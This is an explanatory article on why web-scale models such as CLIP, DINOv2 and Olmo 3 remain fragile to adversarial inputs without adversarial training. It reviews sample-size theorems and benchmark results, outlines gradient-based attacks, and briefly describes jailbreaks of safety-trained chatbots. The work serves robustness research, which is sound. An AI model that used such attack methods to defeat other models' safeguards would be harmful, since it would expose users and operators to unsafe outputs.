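# Why models pretrained on web-scale data remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs without adversarial training

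## What is the data-scarcity account, and why do web-scale models test it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model errs although the correct answer has not changed. Researchers have built such inputs for image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots. One explanation for these errors is that learning to answer correctly under attack takes many more examples than learning to answer correctly on unaltered inputs, and that the datasets researchers first studied were too small. Researchers can now test this explanation on models trained on hundreds of millions of images or trillions of words.

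CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021, is the usual example. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested one version on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP labelled 76.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. A pixel value is the strength of red, green or blue at one point, on a scale from 0 to 255, so this limit is about 1.6% of the range. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, measured 74.9% and 0.0% for a closely related version, and its accuracy was still zero when they halved the limit to 2/255. They describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255.

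### How researchers measure fragility

The 4/255 is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to any single pixel value. Without a budget, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and the model's new answer would be correct. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example if the model gives $z$ a label other than $y$ and no pixel value changes by more than ε, that is, $\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

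Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of initially correct images that the model gets wrong after the attack. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure in robust accuracy, because the attacker may leave it unchanged. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of 25%. In the tests above, the attack success rate against CLIP is 100%.

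Text has no equally natural limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and people who attack chatbots mostly write whatever prompt they like. The best-known attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a safety-trained model give help it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak still fits the definition of an adversarial example, because the wording around the request changes while the right response remains a refusal, but nobody can say how large the change was.

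### Training with and without an attacker

Standard training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error on the data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution the examples come from, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer on $x$ moves away from $y$. In practice developers average over the examples they have. The formula has no term for inputs that lie close to a training image but are not in the data. A model can reach a very low average loss and still fail at a point right beside every photograph, because such points almost never turn up by chance. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial examples are compatible with good ordinary accuracy as long as they make up a tiny part of what the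 distribution produces.

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each image, the inner part searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed image, and the search repeats against the adjusted model. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no change within the budget can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind.

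The search uses the same calculus as training. Training computes how the loss responds to each parameter and changes the parameters to lower it. A gradient attack holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and changes the pixels to raise it. The simplest version changes each pixel value once by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and after each one clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget. Every step needs another pass through the network. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training therefore often adds five to ten times the original computation, and a CLIP training run is already computationally intensive.

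An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers that proposed defences. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

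Part of the trouble was rounding error. When a network is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. On one such network, Croce and Hein divided the raw output scores by a constant, which changed none of the answers, and the attack began to work. The number of steps also matters. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps to try to make a chatbot produce an exact sentence in response to an altered image, and found the attack much less successful with 500. A weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is. CLIP's 0% is therefore reliable, since each success is an altered image that anyone can inspect, but a better attack could lower a high robust accuracy.

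### How CLIP and language models learn

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a piece of text. During training the model receives a batch of images with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. For image $x_i$ with caption $t_i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

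where φ and ψ are the image and text networks, the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from matches. A mirror-image term does the same starting from the caption. The loss falls when an image's vector lies near that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

CLIP can sort images into ImageNet's categories without first being trained on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is nearest to the image's. An attacker only needs to alter the image until its vector is nearer to a different sentence's. Several chatbots that accept pictures, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the same image network and have the same weakness.

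Language models are trained in more stages. In pretraining, a model reads a large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, another 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and 50 or 100 billion more to help the model handle long documents. After these stages, the model continues the text it is given, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, tune it on pairs of better and worse answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

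A model learns to refuse mainly in these later stages, which are small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for everything after Olmo 3's base training, less than 1% of the pretraining total, and only part of that is for safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which they report contains about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations and 26,000 among 270,000 preference pairs. The safety examples come from collections that other researchers had already assembled. The recipe includes no search during training for prompts that defeat the current model, so it has no counterpart to the inner maximum in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

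### Three claims under one name

The data-scarcity account began with a case of overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues applied adversarial training to a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. More data is the usual remedy when what a network learns doesn't carry over to new images, and they suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. They supported this with a theorem about an idealised dataset, for which robust learning needs many times more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. They concluded that the larger need for data explains the difficulty "at least partially".

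Later work broadly agrees that robustness requires more data. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that an accurate and robust model needs more examples than a merely accurate one. They add that most of the experiments use only images and most of the proofs concern simple synthetic data. Some titles made stronger claims than the 2018 paper had, such as *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). Whether more unlabeled data is enough depends on how the data are used, and people who invoke data scarcity may mean any of three claims.

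The lower-bound claim is that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Because the claim is about how much data is necessary, not how much is sufficient, a fragile model with an enormous training set is no evidence against it. If a method reached high robust accuracy on natural images with no more examples than high clean accuracy requires, that would show that the theorem does not apply to natural images, though the theorem itself would still hold.

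The ordinary-data claim is that standard training on enough unperturbed data makes a model robust. CLIP's fragility threatens this version of the data-scarcity account but does not settle the matter, because defenders can reply that 400 million image-text pairs were not enough. A series of models whose robust accuracy stays at zero while the data grow a thousandfold would count heavily against the claim, as would a proof that a model with unlimited ordinary data can remain fragile.

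The adversarial-data claim is that enough data makes a model robust if it is trained adversarially. CLIP's 0% robust accuracy is not evidence against this claim, because OpenAI did not train CLIP adversarially. The claim would be less plausible if robust accuracy levelled off well below clean accuracy as adversarial training used more data, even with a network large enough to fit the data.

An experiment in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) separates the last two claims. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and used a first model to predict the labels. Standard training on the enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Training on the same images with a loss that penalises any change of answer within that limit gave 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy. An earlier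 model with the same kind of loss but no extra images had reached 55.4% robust accuracy. The extra data therefore added about seven points of robustness with adversarial training and none with standard training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found that unlabelled images improve robustness when used in adversarial training.

Half a million images is a small dataset by current standards, however. The claim about ordinary data might hold only at a much larger scale, which is why web-scale models are worth examining.

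| Training data | Size | Relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million images | 26 |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million image–caption pairs | 8,000 |
| DataComp-1B, used by Wang and colleagues | over 1 billion pairs | over 20,000 |
| Largest set in the comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues | 22 billion images | 440,000 |

The comparison is rough because CLIP also has a harder task, with larger images and an open-ended vocabulary instead of ten classes. Image size alone does not explain CLIP's lack of robustness. In the idealised dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested uses about 110 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 network, which would raise the requirement about tenfold, but CLIP had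 8,000 times the data. If enough ordinary images could produce robustness, some sign of it should have appeared by now. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's weakness to the absence of adversarial examples from its pretraining, which is the adversarial-data claim applied to CLIP. Establishing that explanation requires comparing CLIP with a second model trained on comparable data with adversarial examples.

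Text collections are larger still. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists 36 trillion tokens of pretraining for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, about six times Olmo 3's total. For jailbreaks, it is less clear whether the total amount of text or the number of refusal examples matters. Nearly all of those tokens teach a model to continue text, and very few show it refusing a request. The Olmo 3 recipe includes 150,000 safety conversations, about an eighth of the number of images in ImageNet. A language model may therefore train on trillions of tokens and still see rather few examples of refusal, the behaviour that a jailbreak attacks.

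## What do the theorems on sample size prove?

The lower-bound claim rests on theorems about artificial datasets, for which mathematicians can calculate how many examples a model needs to learn robustness. The numbers vary widely. In one theorem, a few hundred examples or somewhat more are enough for data with as many dimensions as a photograph, while in another, 400 million are too few for data with only 36 dimensions. The theorems also differ on whether ordinary data can be enough without adversarial training.

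### Two noisy classes

Schmidt and colleagues start from a dataset with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, which stand in for pixel values. A hidden list θ is the centre of the positive class, and −θ is the centre of the negative class. An example is its class centre plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad y = \pm 1, \quad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

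The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent draws from a bell curve, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, so $\|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, while σ grows as $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions the noise in any single entry is therefore much larger than the signal, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from all the entries.

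A classifier can predict the label of $x$ by multiplying each entry by a weight, adding up the results and taking the sign of the total. An algorithm with a single training example can use that example as the weights $w$, reversing the signs if its label is −1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier errs on at most 1% of new examples, provided σ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

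An attacker who may move each entry by ε does best to push every entry against the sign of its weight. This lowers the total by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each change is small, but there are $d$ of them and they all push the same way. Carmon and colleagues give both error rates in closed form:

$$\text{ordinary error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

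$Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$, so the error is small when the fraction in brackets is large.

Now let $w$ be the average of $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label. Averaging keeps θ and shrinks the noise. The quantity $\langle w,\theta\rangle/\|w\|_2$ comes to about $\sqrt{d}\cdot\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the attacker can subtract at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from it. The classifier is robust once $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$ is comfortably larger than ε. With one example this root is about 1/σ. That is enough for ordinary accuracy, but 1/σ shrinks as the dimension grows and eventually falls below any fixed ε. Solving for $n$ gives

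$$n > \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2},$$

which is on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. In the version that Schmidt and colleagues prove in full, σ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, and $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples keep the robust error at or below 1% for budgets up to 1/4. For budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ a single example is enough.

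This recipe builds the robust classifier by averaging unperturbed examples, without an attacker. The best possible weights for ordinary accuracy are θ, which is also robust, so each additional example tends to improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues point out that in this model any sufficiently accurate linear classifier must be robust. The ordinary-data claim is therefore true for the same dataset that established the lower-bound claim.

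### Why the bound covers every algorithm

A cleverer method than averaging might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out, up to a logarithmic factor. If

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of one half, so below this number of examples learning achieves almost nothing.

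The proof depends on the information in the examples and hardly at all on the learning algorithm. Suppose θ is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of θ is $m$, a shrunken version of their average. Given only these examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $m$, and a new negative example follows one with the same spread centred on $-m$. If no entry of $m$ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any rule for telling them apart is wrong half the time, regardless of how much computing power was used to find it.

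The entries of $m$ typically have size $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, the same quantity that determined whether the average was robust. The largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical size, and this factor produces the logarithm in the lower bound.

The attacker in this proof uses one perturbation per class and needs the training examples but not the model. The same perturbations therefore work against every algorithm that learned from those examples. Researchers had already observed, similarly, that a perturbation made for one neural network often fools another.

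Because the proof averages over random choices of θ, the bound may not hold for an algorithm that has some advance knowledge of θ. Schmidt and colleagues say this is one way learning from real images could avoid the bound, for instance through knowledge built into a network's architecture. They also note that the noise in real images may be much weaker than in their model.

### The size of the gap for images

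A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Even with the generous constant of 64 and a budget of 1/4, the guarantee requires only about 222 examples for the smaller image size and 1,552 for the larger. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, more than 250,000 times 1,552.

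At these dimensions the lower bound is weak. If σ equals $d^{1/4}$ and ε is 1/4, the formula gives about 0.25 examples for the larger images, so it does not rule out learning from a single example. The theorem shows how the required number of examples grows with dimension, but it does not give a number that can be compared with the size of a real dataset. Its ε is also relative to the size of the entries of θ, so an ε of 1/4 does not correspond directly to a perturbation in pixel values such as 4/255.

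Real image classes take more than one example to learn, even without an attacker. Carmon and colleagues adjust the noise so that ordinary learning takes $n_0$ examples, and robust learning then takes about

$$n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

The factor multiplying $n_0$, the number of examples ordinary learning needs, shrinks as $n_0$ grows. With a budget of 1/4, it falls to 1 when $n_0$ reaches 588 for 224 × 224 images and 12 for CIFAR-10 images. Networks need far more photographs than that to reach high ordinary accuracy. If photographs behaved like the Gaussian data, robustness would require hardly any extra examples, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would already have enough. It is therefore hard to attribute CLIP's fragility to the shortage of examples that this model describes.

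### When knowledge of the data replaces examples

The requirement also depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second artificial dataset from Schmidt and colleagues, every entry is exactly +1 or −1. Each class has a pattern, and each entry of an example matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. As in the Gaussian dataset, one example is enough for 1% ordinary error. A classifier that only adds up weighted entries again needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust, and then only to small perturbation budgets. If the classifier first rounds every entry to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, one example is enough for 1% robust error as well, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1.

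MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, resembles this dataset because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues placed a fixed rounding layer at the front of a network, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The layer gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of a tenth of the brightness range, without changing the training algorithm. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour images contain many intermediate values.

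This contrast helps explain how the data-scarcity account arose. In 2018 adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, far above the 47% on CIFAR-10 that prompted the theory. Schmidt and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, including on a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On that set, ordinary accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did. For almost every test budget, the most robust networks were those adversarially trained with the largest perturbations tried. These experiments therefore support the adversarial-data claim, although the classifier in the theorem is trained without an attacker.

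### Extra images without labels

Several groups asked in 2019 whether the additional examples need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* starts from a simple inequality:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{a permitted change alters the answer}] \;+\; \text{ordinary error}$$

An algorithm can estimate the first term on the right from unlabeled images, since it only has to check whether the model's prediction stays the same. Only the second term requires labels, and ordinary learning already makes that term small.

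For the Gaussian dataset, the paper proves that one labelled example and on the order of $d$ unlabelled ones are enough. The algorithm finds the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, which lies close to the line through θ and −θ, and then uses the labelled example to determine which end of the line is positive. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reduces the unlabelled requirement to the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, the same as when every example is labelled. Its method uses the labelled example to guess the other labels and then averages as before.

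Carmon and colleagues analyse the same procedure with $n_0$ labelled examples and explain why wrong guesses do little harm. The first classifier may mislabel as many as a third of the examples. Each mislabelled example pulls the average away from θ, but correctly labelled ones outnumber them and the random noise cancels as the number of examples grows, so the average still points towards θ. Their guarantee needs more unlabelled examples than it would need labelled ones, by a constant factor of 72.

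Guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones on photographs too. Carmon and colleagues reached 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 with robust training on 73,000 labelled house-number images. Adding 531,000 images with guessed labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

The choice of images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, a random 100,000 of the 500,000 extra images gave roughly half the benefit of the full set, though Carmon and colleagues warn that they did not tune training for each amount. Images that rarely showed any of the ten classes gave almost no benefit. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* drew on the same web collection but filtered it differently. Under the strongest attack, robust accuracy was 53.4% with 200,000 extra images and 49.0% with 500,000. The paper attributes the drop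 to the larger set's higher share of unsuitable images. A network about three times as deep, trained with the 200,000 images, reached 56.3%.

However, the experimental results for standard training did not match the theory. Guessing labels and averaging unperturbed examples closes the gap completely in the Gaussian dataset, but standard training with guessed labels left robust accuracy at zero on CIFAR-10. Photographs must differ from the Gaussian data in some way that affects standard training.

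### A dataset that 400 million examples cannot cover

One possible difference is a faint pattern that gives away the label. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, build a dataset around such a pattern. For a given number of training examples $n$, they set the dimension to $d = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 7$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The first $d-1$ entries of each example are independent coin flips, +1 or −1. A rule φ assigns a label to every possible combination of flips, and the last entry repeats that label at a tiny size δ:

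$$y = \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}), \qquad x_d = \delta\, y$$

The rule can be any function at all, and the proof averages over every possible one.

Ordinary learning is trivial on this dataset. The sign of the last entry, $x_d$, is the label, so a classifier that uses only $x_d$ is always correct, whatever the rule. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It ignores $x_d$, rounds the other entries to +1 or −1, which reverses any change smaller than 1, and then applies φ.

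The difficulty lies in learning φ. An attacker can set $x_d$ to zero, which takes a change of only δ, and the classifier then has nothing but the coin flips to go on. If the same combination of flips occurred in training, the algorithm may have memorised its label, so assume that it always answers correctly in such cases. For a combination that did not occur, the training examples contain no information about the label, because φ is equally likely to assign either one. The algorithm is then right half the time. Since $n$ examples cover at most $n$ of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations,

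$$\text{robust error} \;\ge\; \frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right) \;=\; \frac12 - \frac{n}{2^d} \;\ge\; \frac12 - \frac{1}{128}.$$

The last step holds because the choice of $d$ makes $2^d$ at least $128n$. No algorithm averages more than 50.8% robust accuracy over the possible rules, which is hardly better than guessing.

For CLIP's 400 million examples, $\log_2 n$ is about 28.6, which rounds up to 29, so 36 dimensions are enough. Thirty-five coin flips have about 34.4 billion possible outcomes, and 400 million examples cover at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy stays below 50.6%. If the dataset doubled, one more coin flip would restore the bound. The number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension here, but only with its square root in the Gaussian dataset.

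This strongly supports the lower-bound claim, but it does not favour adversarial training over standard training, because the bound covers every algorithm. Adversarial training could teach a network to ignore $x_d$, but the network would still have to guess the label for almost 99% of the combinations. The construction is also a worst case, since φ has no pattern to learn. In photographs, similar pictures usually show the same thing, and learning from examples depends on that.

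Prach and Lampert also prove a result in the opposite direction: unperturbed examples are sufficient in principle. If all entries lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is correct under every change of up to δ per entry, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ unperturbed examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy, on average, against changes of up to δ/2 per entry. The proof uses nearest neighbour, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. This works because examples of different classes must lie at least 2δ apart, and with this many examples almost every new input has a training example within δ. For CIFAR-10 images and a δ of 8/255, however, the formula gives a number with more than 4,600 digits.

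Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the number of images needed in practice is smaller. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour in CIFAR-10 shrinks as the dataset grows, and found that the images behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. They estimate that it would still take at least $10^{31}$ images to bring neighbours close enough.

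### Training-set size and faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert then looked for signs of the same problem in real datasets. Many of their networks have layers that cannot amplify a change to the input, so the researchers can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with such a guarantee. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper limit. They limited the perturbation's overall length, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, to 36/255, so their figures are not comparable with those for per-pixel budgets.

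On subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of training images added about five points of certified robust accuracy. The networks made more passes over the smaller subsets, which kept the amount of computation constant. Training longer on a fixed set of images helped much less. The networks could also fit all 50,000 training images robustly, so capacity was not the limiting factor. Robust accuracy kept improving with up to a million synthetic images, but the gains for certified networks eventually shrank unless the networks were also made larger.

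All the robust models in these comparisons were trained for stability, either with a loss that rewards a safety margin or with random noise added to the images. The choice of loss alone has a large effect. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only a setting in the loss. One version had 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy, and the other had 76.8% and 61.7%. (The 0% means that they could not guarantee robustness on any image, not that an attack succeeded on every image.) The five points per doubling therefore show the value of more data when training already aims at robustness, but not what more data would do under standard training.

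In their other experiment, Prach and Lampert looked for a counterpart to the faint entry $x_d$. Principal component analysis describes each image using 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first few directions capture broad differences in brightness and colour, and the last ones capture very little variation. Prach and Lampert kept only some of the directions and trained both a standard network and a certified one on what remained.

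| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, standard network | Certified robust accuracy, certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The directions after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network given only these directions classified 85% of new images correctly. The certified network did no better than chance (10% for ten classes). These directions contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on real data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Even the last 1,024 directions, with 0.02% of the variance, allowed 39% clean accuracy.

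The first 16 directions behave more like the coin flips. They vary widely, and a standard network could use them to fit at least 99% of its training images, but it classified only 43% of new images correctly. Combining them with the faint directions gives a dataset that, as in the theorem, is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly.

CIFAR-10 as a whole is less extreme. Using only directions 1 to 512 gave 61% certified robust accuracy, almost as much as using the full images, so the dataset contains larger patterns that carry over to new images and that a network could use instead of the faint ones.

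### What standard training does with real images

None of these theorems shows which classifier standard training will produce when several fit the data equally well. This matters little for the Gaussian dataset, because the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also robust. In Prach and Lampert's dataset, the fragile classifier based on $x_d$ and the robust one based on φ both have zero ordinary error, so even a training set that contained every combination of coin flips would not favor the robust one.

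The experiments on CIFAR-10 show that photographs contain both faint and large predictive patterns. How much a network relies on each depends on its architecture, loss and training method, and the lower bounds don't account for any of these. CLIP's 400 million images might contain all the information a robust classifier needs, but standard training might still fail to use it. The theorems therefore don't show whether ten times as much ordinary data would make CLIP robust, or whether any amount would.

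## How robust are vision models trained on web-scale data?

Vision models with only standard training lose almost all their accuracy when an attacker searches for the worst permitted change to an image, whether they were trained on a million images or hundreds of millions. They are much more robust to blur, compression and changes of style, and larger training sets seem to help with these.

### Tests with a worst-case attacker

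CLIP's 0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 comes from a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on five related datasets, which include sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. The same version of CLIP had between 61.0% and 89.1% clean accuracy on these datasets, and 0% under attack on all five.

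Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, covering subjects such as cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0.0%, even though the perturbations were limited to 2/255. In one dataset, the model must decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. CLIP was right on 52.0% of the unaltered images, barely better than chance, but it got every one wrong under attack, so the attacker could evidently push its answer in either direction.

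In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked a version of CLIP by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The attack ran for ten steps, which is short by current standards. ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.7% to 1.15%, and the average over 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. Accuracy held up best on a dataset of everyday objects, where it fell from 85.7% to 14.7%. On car models it fell from 52.0% to 0.02%. With a limit of 4/255, the average over the 16 datasets was 0.09%.

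Xing and colleagues also gave CLIP further standard training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on that dataset rose from 57.6% to 77.1%, but robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by only two points, to 2.2%. Average robust accuracy on the 16 other datasets rose from 2.7% to 2.9%.

Models trained without captions also fail on adversarial inputs, so learning from captions is not what makes CLIP fragile. Meta's DINOv2 models learned from 142 million selected images without captions or labels. They are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. To classify images with a DINOv2 model, researchers usually leave it unchanged and train a small extra layer on its output.

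*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) attacked eight versions of DINOv2, limiting the change to 8/255 per pixel value and the root-mean-square change over the whole image to 1% of the pixel range. The models' ImageNet accuracy was 79.8% to 86.3% on clean images and 0.0% to 0.9% under attack. The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the extra size added less than one percentage point of robust accuracy.

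A second attack by Pulfer and colleagues used no information about the task and only tried to turn DINOv2's output vector away from the one for the unaltered image. The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to between 0.01 and 0.12, so they were nearly perpendicular. Any system that relies on DINOv2's output would then receive an almost unrelated description of the picture.

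Models fail at other tasks in the same way. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) attacked the smallest DINOv2 model with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Its accuracy at naming objects fell from 94.9% to 0.0%, its score for finding other photographs of the same building fell from 84.5 to 0.5, and its typical error in judging distances grew more than tenfold.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a partial exception among detectors of AI-generated images. A white-box attack on detectors built on DINOv2 never succeeded more than 62% of the time, though that rate would still be a serious failure for a detector. The paper attributes this resistance to the "intrinsic stability" of DINOv2's features, which is hard to reconcile with the results above, in which those features turned by about 90 degrees. The detection task or the attack settings seem a likelier explanation.

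Vision transformers trained on labelled images are hardly more robust. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tests one with 84.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the strongest of four white-box attacks at 8/255 reduced that accuracy to 0.5%.

| Model and source | Test images | Clean accuracy | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 76.6% | 4/255 | 0% |
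| CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues | 13 other datasets | 73.1% | 2/255 | 0.0% |
| CLIP, Xing and colleagues | 16 datasets | 61.5% | 1/255 | 2.7% |
| Smallest DINOv2, Belousov and colleagues | Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 94.9% | 3/255 | 0.0% |
| Largest DINOv2, Pulfer and colleagues | ImageNet | 86.3% | 8/255, with a cap on total change | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer trained with labels, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness* | ImageNet | 84.2% | 8/255 | 0.5% |

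When so many scores are close to zero, robust accuracy is little help in comparing fragile models, and the size of the smallest change that fools each model is more informative. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports the median of this size over many images. Under a many-step attack, the median was 0.004 of the pixel range (about 1/255) for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and 0.001 for the CLIP model with the same architecture. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the medians were 0.002 with ImageNet training and 0.001 with CLIP training.

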